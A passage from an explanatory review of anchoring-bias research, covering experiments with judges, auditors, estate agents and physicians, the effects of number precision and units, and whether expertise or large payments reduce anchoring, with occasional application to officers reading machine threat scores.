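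Students could turn back to the earlier speech, which may have weakened any effect of order. Imhoff and Nickolaus reply that real judges also have both demands in their notes, which seems a fair answer if the question is how to run a trial. With about 80 students in each of the six groups, the experiment was large enough to detect a moderate effect. It is better evidence than an unpublished manuscript, and it makes a disadvantage of the kind Englich described unlikely, at least in the judge's own reaction.

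However, Englich also argued that the prosecutor's demand influences defense lawyers, who move their own recommendations toward it without noticing. Imhoff and Nickolaus fixed the defense's demands in advance, so their experiment could not detect this. They doubt that well-prepared lawyers would be influenced this way, but the German studies give little reason to expect that preparation protects anyone. If hearing the prosecutor led a defense lawyer to ask for ten months more, the sentence would be nearly four months longer, going by the students' results. Letting the defense speak first would prevent that, although the prosecutor might then anchor on the defense's demand.

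Sentences varied more when the two demands were further apart. The standard deviation was 14 to 21 months when the demands differed by 30 months, and 28 to 31 when they differed by 126. Imhoff and Nickolaus infer that some students followed the prosecution and others the defense, instead of each student combining the two. But the spread would also grow if every student averaged the two demands but weighted them differently. In either case, a defendant's sentence depends more on which judge hears the case when the lawyers' demands are far apart.

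These results do not show that the students made a mistake. Both demands came from legal professionals who had studied the case, and Imhoff and Nickolaus acknowledge that a rational judge might well take them into account. No one can calculate how much weight the demands deserved, because there is no correct sentence to compare them with.

### Pooled results and publication bias

Bystranowski and colleagues' 2021 meta-analysis of legal anchoring covered 29 studies with 93 effect sizes and 8,549 participants. The average effect size was d = 0.58 when researchers compared people who saw an anchor with people who saw none, and d = 0.91 when they compared a high anchor with a low one. One would expect the second effect to be larger, since high and low anchors pull judgments in opposite directions.

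Both averages are probably too high. Bystranowski and colleagues found some evidence of possible publication bias, which arises when journals are less likely to print studies with small or insignificant effects. A small study reaches statistical significance only if it finds a large effect, so published small studies tend to overstate the average effect. The early studies of German judges are vulnerable to this because their samples were small (19 in one case). The experiment by Imhoff and Nickolaus is less vulnerable because it was large and preregistered. It found effect sizes of about 0.6 between groups that differed only in the prosecution's demand.

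The pooled averages are also weak evidence about judges, because most of the studies used laypeople as mock jurors and most concerned damages in civil cases rather than criminal sentences. The analysis found preliminary signs that legal expertise and the relevance of the anchor influence the anchoring effect, but few of the studies tested both professionals and laypeople.

### What written cases leave open

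Judges in these experiments decide a hypothetical case after reading a few pages, whereas in a real trial they hear the prosecutor's number after hours or days of evidence. Bystranowski and colleagues suspected that an anchor stands out more in a short written summary, so they predicted larger effects with such materials. Imhoff and Nickolaus think people consider hypothetical cases less carefully and so rely more on mental shortcuts. If they are right, the experiments overstate the effect of anchors in court.

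Englich and Soder argue that careful thought can strengthen anchoring, because people who search their memory more thoroughly find more facts that fit the anchor. A conscientious judge might therefore anchor more with a real defendant than with an invented one. Experiments with invented cases cannot settle whether this happens. Records of real sentences are also hard to interpret, because prosecutors ask for more when the crime is worse, so a long sentence after a high request may reflect the crime rather than anchoring.

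Experiments with written cases can show that judges are inconsistent. If two groups of judges read the same file and differ only in an irrelevant number they are given, a difference between their sentences must be arbitrary, even if no one knows which sentence was right. The case for arbitrariness is strongest when the number is plainly random, but there is less evidence for this than the dice study's fame suggests. No one appears to have published a direct replication of that study. Imperatrice and colleagues adapted its design for an AI decision model called Jev and found an anchoring index of only 0.05, but that result is not evidence of how lawyers behave. FORRT's *Subliminal anchoring* entry lists two large preregistered attempts to replicate a different study from the same circle of researchers, on anchors shown too briefly for people to notice, and both failed. These failures do not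 count directly against the dice study, whose participants saw the number and wrote it down themselves, but they are a reason to repeat it, preferably with established judges and without first asking them whether the number on the dice is too high.

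## Experiments with auditors, property appraisers and physicians

Experimenters can give auditors a company profit figure that is wrong by a known amount and test whether an anchor makes them more likely to accept it. This isn't possible with prison sentences, because no one can say what the correct sentence is.

### Auditors and the client's balance

Auditors check figures that the client's management has already prepared, such as the balances for inventory or gross profit. They decide whether each balance contains a material misstatement, meaning an error large enough to matter to people who rely on the accounts. The previous year's audit file gives them another starting point, since it holds the earlier figures and the auditors' conclusions about them. Both the balances and the file are informative anchors. A balance is evidence of the true figure, although management may have reasons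 to distort it.

In an early experiment, reported in *Anchoring and adjustment in probabilistic inference in auditing* (1981), Joyce and Biddle asked some auditors whether significant fraud by executives occurred at more or fewer than 10 of every 1,000 audited companies. They asked others the same question with 200 in place of 10. According to Collins, in *Heuristics in corporate decision making*, auditors given the low number then made estimates about a third as high as those made by auditors given the high number.

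Auditors had little reason to rely on the number in the question, though they might have taken 200 as a hint that fraud was common. Undetected fraud is hard to count, so a wide range of answers would have seemed plausible. But estimating a national fraud rate isn't part of an ordinary audit, and Joyce and Biddle did not find anchoring in every task they set.

Kinney and Uecker (1982), in *Mitigating the Consequences of Anchoring in Auditor Judgments*, used two tasks closer to auditors' work. In compliance testing, an auditor examines a sample of transactions to judge how well one of the client's controls is working. In analytical review, the auditor predicts a balance from other information and compares the prediction with the client's recorded balance. Audit seniors gave answers consistent with anchoring in both tasks. Kinney and Uecker pointed out the value of making the prediction without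 considering the recorded balance. They also proposed a procedure for judging samples, and the American accounting profession used their results when it wrote a standard on audit sampling.

It wasn't clear what the auditors in the sampling task had anchored on. Kinney and Uecker suggested that the auditors started from even odds. Butler later compared several possible anchors in two experiments and concluded that experienced auditors start from an "internal anchor" of 5 to 10 percent when they assess risk. If that figure reflects what auditors usually find, it is a sensible starting point.

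### A planted error in gross profit

Later studies confirmed that auditors' predictions move toward a balance they have seen, but did not follow the auditors through the rest of the procedure. Pike, Curtis and Chui (2013) studied the whole procedure in *How Does an Initial Expectation Bias Influence Auditors' Application and Performance of Analytical Procedures?* They gave 59 audit seniors from a Big 4 firm, with about four years' experience on average, a case based on a real audit. The client reported a gross profit of $20.03 million, which was $1 million too high. All the auditors received background information and three years of audited accounts, and predicted this year's gross profit. About half could see the client's figure when they made their prediction.

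Everyone then saw the figure, and a manager asked them to investigate it. They received five possible explanations for the rise in profit, with the results of an audit test for each. Two, such as cheaper raw materials, involved no error. The other three were accounting errors, including the true cause, which was that management had not properly updated its standard costs (the planned costs used in the accounts) to match actual costs.

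| | Saw the balance before predicting | Saw the balance after predicting |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | $19.74 million | $18.09 million |
| Chose an innocent explanation | 65% | 15% |
| Identified the actual error | 13% | 54% |

Auditors who had seen the balance made predictions that were, on average, 85 percent of the way from the other group's average to the client's figure. This effect is very large compared with those in the experiments with judges.

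Whether it was a mistake to move toward the client's balance depends on the purpose of the prediction. The true gross profit was about $19.03 million, so the average prediction was slightly closer to the truth in the group that had seen the balance. Someone who only wanted the best guess would have been right to give the client's figure some weight. But the prediction is meant to test that figure. As Pike and colleagues point out, an auditor who uses the balance to predict the balance is reasoning in a circle. Moving 85 percent of the way toward it removes 85 percent of the discrepancy the test is meant to reveal. Similarly, an air-defense officer's rating is a poor check on a machine's score if it already includes that score, even though the score may deserve weight in the final decision.

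Pike and colleagues explain their results by selective accessibility, and argue that the facts the balance brings to mind influence the investigation. They point out that, of the auditors who picked out the most relevant test result, only two of six in the first group named the right cause, compared with 14 of 16 in the second. These numbers are small, and there is a simpler explanation. An auditor who has just predicted $19.7 million has little reason to suspect a balance of $20 million, whatever facts come to mind.

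The experiment also used only a false balance, so it could not show whether auditors who predict without seeing the client's figure raise more false alarms when that figure is correct. The same problem arose with the online workers who followed a model's wrong predictions. Missing a $1 million error is probably worse than investigating a correct balance, so Pike and colleagues' result is still a serious concern. In a real audit, a senior colleague's review might catch some of these mistakes.

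### Last year's ratings

Audit firms often give their staff workpapers that already contain last year's answers. Bonner and Majors (2025), in *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors' Risk Assessment Accuracy*, tested the effect on 111 audit staff with an average of 14 months' experience. They rated 19 risks at a client on a scale of 1 to 5. Half the staff worked on forms that already showed last year's ratings and evidence, and the rest had blank forms. Since the previous year, eight risks had risen, six had fallen and five had stayed the same.

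Staff with prefilled forms were worse at spotting the risks that had changed. An earlier study by Bonner, Majors and Ritter found this too, and also that prefilled forms made auditors more accurate on risks that had not changed.

This measures the additional effect of making last year's ratings the default, so that they stand unless someone changes them. It is not quite a test of anchoring on those ratings, because staff with blank forms could look them up in a separate file. Bonner and Majors suggest that people may keep a default because they think the firm approves of it, because they expect to regret a mistake less if they did nothing, or because keeping it takes less effort. An auditor could keep a rating for any of these reasons even if it did not change what they believe about the risk.

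Last year's rating deserves a lot of weight if risks seldom change. In this experiment 14 of the 19 risks had changed, which favors the blank form. Bonner and Majors acknowledge that prefilled forms may suit audits where risks are stable, and firms also value them for consistency. If an auditor misses a rise in risk, the firm may do too little testing and overlook a misstatement, whereas missing a fall wastes time.

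### Management's label for a weakness

Managers also classify problems in their company's internal controls by severity, and auditors have to make their own assessment. Earley, Hoffman and Joe (2008), in *Reducing Management's Influence on Auditors' Judgments*, found that knowing management's classification influenced auditors' initial assessments. Their design allowed them to conclude that this influence was unintentional, rather than a deliberate use of the classification as evidence.

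The experiment is useful because the anchor was a category and, unlike "a very heavy person", a possible answer to the question. The label "hostile" on an officer's screen is also a category and a possible answer.

Management may want to play down the faults in its controls, but it knows those controls better than an outsider does, so its classification deserves some weight. The influence Earley and colleagues found was therefore not necessarily too large. But auditors who don't notice the influence can't adjust it to match how much they trust management. The influence was weaker when auditors had to assess and write down how likely the problem was to affect the accounts and how large the effect would be.

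### Whether an independent estimate helps

Many figures in a company's accounts are estimates, such as the amount it will lose on bad loans. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of American public companies, lets auditors test these estimates in one or more of three ways. They can examine the method, data and assumptions behind management's estimate, develop an independent estimate and compare it with management's, or look at later events that show how accurate the estimate was. The PCAOB's *Audit Focus* (2025), a guide by the board's staff, warns that auditors may "anchor on management's estimates" and give too much weight to evidence that confirms them.

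Even an independent estimate can be anchored before the auditor has calculated anything, because the rules do not require auditors to make it blind. They have to take account of what they know about the company's process, including its main assumptions. They may also use the company's method and change only some of the assumptions, provided that they test whatever they borrow.

The timing of an auditor's own estimate also seems to matter, though not in the way Kinney and Uecker's advice would suggest. Fitzgerald, Wolfe and colleagues (2020), in *Can Auditor-Developed Independent Estimates Reduce Management's Biasing Influence?*, had auditors develop an independent estimate either before or after management tried to persuade them. Auditors who made their estimate afterward were less susceptible to management's influence, while those who made it beforehand remained susceptible. The researchers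 attribute this to a recency effect.

Another version of the paper, *When Does Developing an Independent Estimate Reduce the Biasing Influence of Management Preferences?*, reports that auditors instead showed a primacy effect in a supplementary experiment that left out the independent estimate.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Pike and colleagues, whose auditors did better when they made their prediction first. One possible reason is that those auditors still had to work through five explanations and five test results after seeing the balance, so the client's figure was not the last thing they considered. The two experiments also measured different things, since an auditor can resist management's arguments and still fail to find a specific error. A useful next experiment would have auditors make a blind estimate, hear from management, and then return to their own evidence.

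### Estate agents and the list price

Northcraft and Neale (1987) tested anchoring outside the laboratory by having estate agents and students tour a real house and estimate its value. Everyone received the same information except for the list price, which the experimenters varied.

Agents who saw a list price of $119,900 valued the house at $114,204 on average, while those who saw $149,900 valued it at $128,754. The valuations differed by $14,550 and the list prices by $30,000, which gives an anchoring index of about 49 percent. A later experiment with agents and students, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, found an index of 67 percent among the agents.

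According to an account of Northcraft and Neale's study on the news site interest.co.nz, 81 percent of the real estate agents said the list price had no effect on their decision, compared with 63 percent of the people who did not work in real estate. The two groups' valuations, however, were not very different.

A list price is normally reasonable to use in a valuation. Sellers usually choose it on the advice of an agent who has looked at recent sales, and the agents in the experiment could not have known that the researchers had changed it. They also seem to have been more suspicious of the higher price, since their average valuation was 5 percent below the lowest list price but 14 percent below the highest. The valuations alone do not show that the agents gave the price too much weight.

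The denials are more worrying because an agent who believes that the valuation came entirely from knowledge of the market has no reason to ask who set the list price, or to ignore it if the seller is greedy, as an agent who knowingly relied on it could. The client may also treat the valuation as independent confirmation of the list price, even though it is largely based on that price. However, some agents may have known that they used the price and been unwilling to admit it, since clients pay them for their own judgment.

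### Physicians and arbitrary probabilities

In *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors and Patients* (Brewer, Chapman and colleagues, 2007), physicians had much less reason to treat the anchor as informative. Brewer and colleagues mailed a case to family physicians in Iowa, and 191 replied. The patient was a 32-year-old woman with a cough, chest pain and shortness of breath. Some of her results suggested a pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blockage in the lungs, and others counted against it. Each physician first said whether the chance of an embolism was above or below a given figure, either 1 percent or 90 percent, then estimated the chance and chose what to do next.

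Their estimates averaged 23 percent after the low anchor and 53 percent after the high one, which gives an index of about 0.34. No one told them that the anchors were arbitrary, so some may have taken 90 percent as a hint that the case was serious. But a number in a survey question is poor evidence about a patient and hardly justifies a difference of 30 percentage points. Telling some of the physicians that a patient advocacy group would review their answers made no difference.

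The anchor had no detectable effect on treatment, which Brewer and colleagues scored by each physician's most aggressive choice (waiting, testing, or treating with drugs or in the hospital). This is surprising, because physicians who gave higher estimates generally chose more aggressive treatment. In a parallel experiment with HIV-positive patients, the anchor changed their estimates of the risk to a partner after a condom broke (43 percent versus 64 percent) but had no detectable effect on the action they recommended.

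Brewer and colleagues favor the explanation that two effects cancel out. The high anchor brings to mind reasons to suspect an embolism, which encourages treatment, but it also makes a given estimate feel lower by comparison, which discourages it. This explanation isn't very convincing, because the two effects would have to be about equal in both experiments. Perhaps the anchor changed the number physicians wrote down but not their view of the patient, as scale distortion would predict. The journal's editor also suggested that anchors may have no effect on treatment and that the link between estimates and treatment may come from something else. For example, physicians who worry more might both give higher estimates and treat more aggressively.

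The treatment measure may also have been too coarse. Of the 174 physicians in the analysis, 112 chose testing as their most aggressive step. Because an embolism can kill, a physician has good reason to order a scan whether they put the chance at 23 percent or 53 percent. An anchor can change a decision only if it moves the estimate past the point where the physician would act differently. Brewer and colleagues' result is therefore reassuring about this patient, but less so about a patient for whom the choice is finely balanced. They also point out that a physician may pass a distorted estimate on to a patient, who then acts on it.

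*Cognitive Biases Can Influence Doctors' Decisions* reports that, in emergency-department records, the tests physicians order are linked to the reason for the visit noted at check-in. This also suggests that what physicians read first can affect what they do.

### A colleague's assessment

Physicians are more likely to see a colleague's earlier assessment than to see an arbitrary percentage. Liaw, Welsh and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise and Anchoring Bias in Medical Decision Making*, gave medical scenarios containing such an assessment to 124 people, from medical students to practicing physicians. Participants anchored on the assessment. The effect did not differ significantly with their level of training and was unrelated to whether they described themselves as rational or intuitive decision-makers. They relied on the assessment more when its source had greater expertise.

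As Liaw and colleagues acknowledge, relying more on an expert is reasonable because experts should usually know more. The danger is that people will trust an expert's mistakes as much as the expert's correct judgments.

The lack of a difference between students and physicians is harder to justify. If practicing physicians make more accurate estimates than students, they should move less toward the same colleague's assessment. Equal movement would mean that the students moved too little, the physicians moved too much, or experience did not improve accuracy in these scenarios. But with 124 people spread over several levels of training, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

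## Experiments on how the number is written: precision, rounding and scale

An anchor can be written in different ways with little or no change in its value. A threat score might read 70 or 71.3, and a prison sentence might be five years or 60 months. If the way a number is written changes people's judgments, whoever designs the form or display has some influence over the result.

### Why a precise number might pull harder

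Janiszewski and Uy (2008), in *Precision of the anchor influences the amount of adjustment*, reported that people stay closer to a precise anchor than to a round one. They explained this with a version of the adjustment account in which people take smaller steps from a more precise anchor, so the same number of steps covers less distance. A buyer might think in steps of $500 or $1,000 when a car is priced at $28,000, but in steps of $50 or $250 when it is priced at $27,750. An officer might likewise move from a score of 70 to 65 and then 60, but from 71.3 only to 71 and then 70.

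Replication Index's *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 111)* (2018) reviews the study and a later attempt to replicate part of it. The original experiments had between 43 and 149 participants. Janiszewski and Uy also found that, in 12,581 home sales, the precision of the list price was related to the sale price, even after controlling for the list price itself. But sellers who choose precise prices may differ from other sellers in ways that also affect the sale.

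The most direct test of Janiszewski and Uy's explanation looked at people's motivation to adjust. People with more reason to move away from the anchor should take more steps, which should widen the gap between the effects of precise and round anchors. The gap nearly doubled in the original experiment, which had 59 participants. The replication, with about twice as many participants, again found that precise anchors had more influence, but the gap did not widen. FORRT records this as a success, while Replication Index argues that the replication failed because the widening gap was the main result. The replication supports the effect of precision but not their explanation of it. Time-pressure experiments by Röseler and colleagues also cast doubt on the explanation, because they found no sign of slow, step-by-step movement.

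The rival account is conversational inference: people assume that speakers give only as much detail as they can vouch for, so they take a precise number as a sign that the speaker knows the subject. Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, tested this by asking 112 Americans online what a retailer had paid for a DVD drive. When the retailer gave the selling price, people put the cost $8.20 below a price of $30 but only $4.70 below $29.75. When they were told that a computer program had averaged the prices at three shops, precision made no significant difference ($7.60 and $8.10).

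This result matters for threat scores, which also come from a computer, but the evidence is weak because each group had fewer than 30 people. People may also have read a computed average of $30 as exact, and therefore just as precise as $29.75.

Another of their experiments varied how useful the extra digit was. Participants learned that the basketball player ranked fifth in shooting accuracy made either 50 or 50.2 percent of his shots. A fraction of a percentage point is useful for estimating the accuracy of a player ranked close to him, but almost useless for one ranked 100 places lower. The precise figure raised estimates for the player ranked eighth from 41.0 to 47.3 percent, but had no significant effect on estimates for the player ranked 108th.

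### Experts and excessive precision

If precision works by signaling competence, it could backfire with people who know how sellers normally behave. Loschelder, Friese and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 1,320 people in Germany (*The too-much precision effect*, 2016).

In the first experiment, 223 estate agents with an average of 17 years' experience and 230 people from other occupations read a detailed listing for a house. The listed price was €980,000 or a more precise figure close to it, such as €978,790 or €978,781.63. Participants made a counteroffer and named the most they would pay. Among the amateurs, each extra digit raised that maximum by about €29,500. Among the agents, the fitted curve rises from about €641,000 for the round price to €724,000 for a price with five digits before the zeros, then falls to €616,000 for a price quoted to the cent.

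The second experiment found the same pattern with a diamond necklace priced at about €180,000. The experts were 207 goldsmiths and jewelers, and the amateurs were 225 people from other occupations. The remaining experiments compared fewer levels of precision, and in two of them some sellers or job candidates gave a reason for the precise figure. The average maximum prices were:

| Participants and item | Round | Moderately precise | Very precise | Very precise, with a reason |
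|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estate agents, chemical plant | €19.64 million | €21.95 million | €19.85 million | Not tested |
| Car salespeople, used car | €22,447 | €23,931 | €20,929 | €23,350 |
| Car mechanics, same car | €21,875 | €23,285 | €23,586 | €24,222 |
| Recruiters, starting salary | €41,700 | €43,393 | €42,016 | €43,325 |

The seller of the chemical plant asked for €26,000,000, €25,750,000 or €25,748,637. None of these prices includes cents, so the agents were not reacting to how odd cents look in a large price. They were willing to pay over €2 million more when the seller asked for €250,000 less, which is hard to explain unless precision affected them.

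The car experiment separates knowledge of the product from experience of bargaining. The mechanics had worked with cars for about as long as the salespeople, but a mechanic typically negotiated one sale a year and a salesperson 125. Only the salespeople reacted against the very precise price.

Giving a reason for the precise figure removed most of this reaction. The car's owner, for example, claimed to have corrected an expert's appraisal for a small scratch and other factors. Loschelder and colleagues take the result as evidence that experts penalize sellers who seem incompetent. However, an expert's appraisal is also evidence of what the car is worth, so the salespeople may have been right to offer more. The experiment with 171 recruiters is a better test because candidates who asked for round and moderately precise salaries sometimes gave reasons too. Reasons helped most when the request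 was very precise, as the competence account predicts, but the interaction fell just short of statistical significance.

Loschelder and colleagues also found that participants' ratings of the seller's competence statistically accounted for the effects of precision, but the number of digits in participants' counteroffers did not. They used the number of digits to measure how finely people were thinking, which is a crude measure because a buyer can think in small steps and still offer a round sum.

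The difference between the experts' curve and the amateurs' line was not quite significant in the first two experiments, but it was clear when Loschelder and colleagues pooled all five. In a preregistered field experiment, *How and Why Different Forms of Expertise Moderate Anchor Precision*, Frech, Loschelder and Friese (2019) had 400 estate agents negotiate over either a house or a motor yacht. Very precise prices again backfired, for both the house and the yacht. Estate agents have no special knowledge of what yachts cost, so their experience of bargaining seems to be enough to produce the reaction. Two of the three researchers had worked on the original study, so a replication by another group would still be useful.

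These experts were judging a person. Loschelder and colleagues suspect that the reaction requires a human counterpart and a market in which round numbers are normal. They note that it might not occur in stock trading, where precise prices are standard. An officer who sees decimals on every track has no reason to find 71.3 strange. Schultze and Loschelder's preregistered study of 195 participants, *How numeric advice precision affects advice taking* (2020), also showed no sign of a backlash. Participants followed advice somewhat more as it became more precise, and they tended to follow it more when they thought its quality was higher.

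### Why the results differ

*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* found that precision had a small or null effect. By contrast, Loschelder and colleagues counted 49 studies published up to March 2016, all of which found that more precise anchors had more influence. Such uniform results suggest publication bias, because some small studies should miss even a real effect by chance. The metastudy was preregistered and large, so it is the better guide to how much precision matters on average.

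The effect could still be substantial in some settings. Most of the strong results come from prices, where a seller chooses the number and a buyer has good reason to wonder why. People may care less about the exact digits in a general-knowledge question. Studies of experts can also miss the effect if they compare the wrong levels of precision. The estate agents' maximum prices for the chemical plant differed by only about 1 percent between the round and the very precise price, and the effect of precision was visible only at the price in between.

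It is reasonable to respond to precision if the digits reflect how accurate the estimate is. A careful appraiser might quote a precise figure only after detailed work, so a buyer could reasonably give it more weight. But software usually prints the same number of decimals however uncertain the estimate is. In the earlier example, the correct weight for a score with a standard error of 12.2 points was 0.4. An officer who took a decimal point as a sign that the standard error was only 5 points would give the score a weight of 0.8, twice the correct weight.

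### Months and years

Units can change a judgment even when no one suggests a number. At a conference in Denver in 2010, Rachlinski and colleagues gave American judges a one-page case about a 23-year-old man who had pleaded guilty to voluntary manslaughter. He had stabbed another customer to death in a bar after the victim claimed to have slept with the man's fiancée. The judges had to choose a sentence without regard to the maximum in their own jurisdiction. Half the forms asked for the sentence in years and half in months.

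The 71 judges who answered in years gave an average sentence of 9.7 years, while the 60 who answered in months gave an average of 66.4 months, or 5.5 years. Only one of those 60 imposed a sentence longer than 12.5 years, compared with about a quarter of the judges who answered in years. Experience on the bench made no detectable difference.

Rachlinski and colleagues give an explanation similar to that of scale distortion theory. Because 108 is a large number, 108 months seems longer than nine years. The judges could easily have converted between months and years, but apparently many did not.

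A form that asked for months might also have implied that the crime was relatively minor, because some jurisdictions use months for less serious crimes and years for more serious ones. That would be a poor reason to cut a sentence by more than 40 percent when every judge had read the same facts, and the sentences were inconsistent whichever explanation is right.

Judges probably get used to their own scale, so the result does not imply that courts that sentence in months are more lenient. In 1991, Finland told its courts to express short prison sentences in days instead of months, and sentences became shorter, but other reforms took effect at the same time. Rachlinski and colleagues also suspect that the effect could reverse for very long sentences, because the difference between 300 and 360 months may seem smaller than that between 25 and 30 years.

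The units of an anchor can also change its influence. Rachlinski and colleagues describe an experiment by McAuliff and Bornstein in which mock jurors awarded damages for two years of pain and suffering. The plaintiff's lawyer asked for either $175,000, $7,300 a month or $10 an hour, which come to nearly the same total. The lump sum and the hourly rate led to the highest awards. Jurors may have compared the rates with wages, and $10 an hour is a modest wage while $7,300 a month is a high one.

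These findings may apply even more strongly to threat ratings, which have no natural unit such as a month. An officer who rates an aircraft 6 out of 10 might not rate it 60 out of 100, so a rule for acting on ratings from one scale may not work on the other.

### Extreme and implausible anchors

An anchor further from what people would otherwise say usually moves them more. In exploratory analyses, *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* found that extremity and informativeness were the two factors that mattered most. But people can move a smaller fraction of the distance to a more extreme anchor, as Chapman and Johnson found. Suppose officers who see no score rate an aircraft 50, those who see 70 rate it 58, and those who see 95 rate it 62. The score of 95 moves ratings by 12 points and the score of 70 by only 8, but those are 27 percent and 40 percent of the distance to each anchor.

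Even implausible anchors can influence judgment. Rachlinski and colleagues cite an experiment that asked students whether the average textbook in the campus bookstore cost more or less than $7,163.52. These students then gave higher estimates than students who had not seen the figure. In court, some researchers have found a boomerang effect, in which an absurdly high demand damages the plaintiff's credibility and leads to a lower award. Bystranowski and colleagues contrast this with experiments in which even extreme demands raised awards, including Chapman and Bornstein's request for $1 billion. The boomerang effect, like the backlash against overly precise prices, probably requires someone whose credibility can suffer.

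Earlier studies of advice suggested that people give it less weight the more it differs from their own opinion. In *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015) question this on the basis of six experiments. They measure how far people move their estimates in absolute terms, as well as how much weight they give the advice. Both measures are needed because a commander who gives little weight to a wildly wrong score may still move their estimate a long way.

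*Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) reports seven studies with 5,279 participants in which the range of permitted answers affected how far people adjusted from the anchor. The researchers based the manipulation on the last digit of participants' phone numbers, so participants could see that it was random. If people avoid adjustments that feel extreme relative to the permitted range, an officer might be less willing to change a score by 15 points when the software allows changes of up to 20 than when it allows up to 50.

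### Ranges, words and colors

A display could show a given risk as a score of 71.3, a range from 60 to 80, the word "high" or the color red. None of the experiments above compared these four formats, and the professionals in them were judges, recruiters and sellers, not military personnel.

In *Combining Forecasts From Advisors*, Strueder and Windschitl discuss work by Mislavsky and Gaertig on how people combine two forecasts given in words or in numbers. People who hear "rather likely" from two advisors often conclude that the event is more likely than either advisor suggested. They do this less often with numbers, so two forecasts of 70 percent are more likely to leave them near 70. The more extreme conclusion is reasonable if the advisors have separate evidence. If a machine and a radar operator both rely on the same radar return, that conclusion counts the same evidence twice, and a display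 that uses words might encourage this.

A range shows the officer how uncertain the machine's estimate is, which the officer needs to know to weight it properly. But a range also contains three possible anchors (the two ends and the middle), and it isn't obvious in advance which would have the most influence. An experiment comparing all four formats would have to measure the decision itself, such as whether the officer would issue a warning or fire, because movement toward a color such as red can't be expressed as a percentage.

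## Whether expertise and incentives reduce anchoring

Most participants in anchoring experiments know little about the question and lose nothing by answering badly, whereas professionals usually know more and have more at stake. The experiments with judges, auditors and physicians give some reason to doubt that these differences reduce anchoring, but few of them compared professionals with novices, and fewer still varied the stakes. Studies of students and online volunteers have tested the effects of knowledge and payment more directly.

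### The average effect and its spread

The largest pooled analysis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, covers 2,601 effect sizes, of which 1,280 compare a high anchor with a low one. The average effect was g = 0.825 (95 percent confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884). The analysis found extensive publication bias, but the average remained large after correction. Effects were weaker for random anchors, and smaller or null when participants had an incentive to be accurate or when researchers tried to counteract the bias.

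The narrow confidence interval describes only the average. Individual results varied a great deal. In the analysis, I², the share of this variation due to real differences between the studies rather than chance, was about 94 percent.

I² is the proportion of the variance in results that comes from differences in the true effects, so estimating how far apart those effects are also requires knowing the size of the studies. If a typical study had two groups of 100 people, chance alone would give the results a variance of about 0.022. For this to be only 6 percent of the total, the true effects would need a standard deviation of about 0.57, and 95 percent of them would lie between roughly −0.3 and 1.9. The next experiment might therefore find no anchoring, or twice the average effect. With smaller groups, the implied range would be wider.

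The average is therefore a poor prediction for any particular officer, machine and display. It is more useful to know which conditions make anchoring stronger or weaker.

### Why studies of payment disagree

*50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier paper, reported the pooled analysis and the preregistered metastudy. Both found less anchoring among people with more knowledge. In the pooled analysis, effects were also smaller in studies with incentives, but in *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, incentives made little or no difference. The same was true of telling people whether the anchor was too high or too low, and of putting a page break between the anchor and the estimate.

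The two methods can disagree because the pooled analysis compares studies that paid participants for accuracy with studies that did not, and those studies may differ in other ways. Suppose that payment has no effect, but that random anchors produce an effect of 0.4 and other anchors an effect of 1.0. If 80 percent of the paid studies and 20 percent of the unpaid studies use random anchors, the average effects will be 0.52 and 0.88, and payment will seem to reduce anchoring by about two-fifths. This could easily happen because economists usually pay their participants and may also design their experiments differently from psychologists. Publication bias could also make payment seem to reduce anchoring if journals are more likely to publish weak results from paid experiments than from unpaid ones.

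The metastudy was designed to test causes, so it is better evidence on whether payment itself reduces anchoring. But it can't rule out an effect from payments much larger than those it tested.

The metastudy's result on knowledge is less secure than its result on incentives because it measured subjective knowledge (how much people think they know). People who feel knowledgeable may differ from others in ways that also affect anchoring.

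### A month's income for a correct answer

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, kept down the cost of testing very large payments by working in Nairobi, where a bonus of 13,000 Kenyan shillings (about $130) was slightly more than the median participant's monthly income. They gave each of 1,236 college students two of four kinds of problem, and about half of the students answered questions about anchoring.

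The anchor depended on the last digit of the student's phone number. If that digit was 4 or lower, the student entered the first two digits of their year of birth, which gave 19 or 20. Otherwise the student entered 100 minus those two digits, which gave 80 or 81. The student then said whether, for example, light takes more or fewer minutes than the anchor to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, and estimated the time. To earn a bonus, an answer had to be within 2 of the correct one.

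| Bonus for a correct answer | Average time per question | Rise in the estimate for each extra point in the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88 seconds | 0.49 |
| $1.30 | 98 seconds | 0.49 |
| $130 | 121 seconds | 0.51 |

The last column is close to an anchoring index, because the low and high anchors were about 60 points apart. Students spent 24 percent longer on each question when the bonus was $130 instead of $1.30, so they seem to have believed the bonus was real and tried harder. They still anchored just as much, and they were no less likely to give the anchor as their answer.

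The comparison between the two bonuses is the most reliable, because Enke and colleagues assigned the bonuses to sessions at random. The unpaid questions always came first, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparison between unpaid and paid answers. The experiment might have missed a moderate reduction in anchoring, such as from 0.49 to 0.35, but probably not a much larger one.

Enke and colleagues asked 45 researchers and 23 Harvard students to predict the results for all the problems. On average, the forecasters expected the small bonus to improve performance by about 25 percent and the large bonus by another 25 percent. Anchoring was one of the problems on which they most overestimated the effect of money.

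The large bonus did help with trick questions, such as how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The intuitive answer is 10, but checking the sum shows that the correct answer is 5. Students' accuracy on these questions was about 10 percentage points higher when the stakes were high. Such answers are much easier to check than an estimate of how long light takes to reach Jupiter.

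Enke and colleagues also see their result as evidence against a theory by Lieder and colleagues, in which people stop adjusting once further thought is no longer worth the effort. If so, higher pay should reduce anchoring. But further thought is only worth the effort if it improves the answer, and students who did not know the distance to Jupiter may have had nothing useful to think about.

Professionals with a lot at stake can often gather more evidence, which these students couldn't do. A physician can order a scan, and an officer can call an aircraft by radio. High stakes could improve their decisions by leading them to do this, even if the stakes don't reduce anchoring on the evidence already available.

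### Trying harder without knowing which way to adjust

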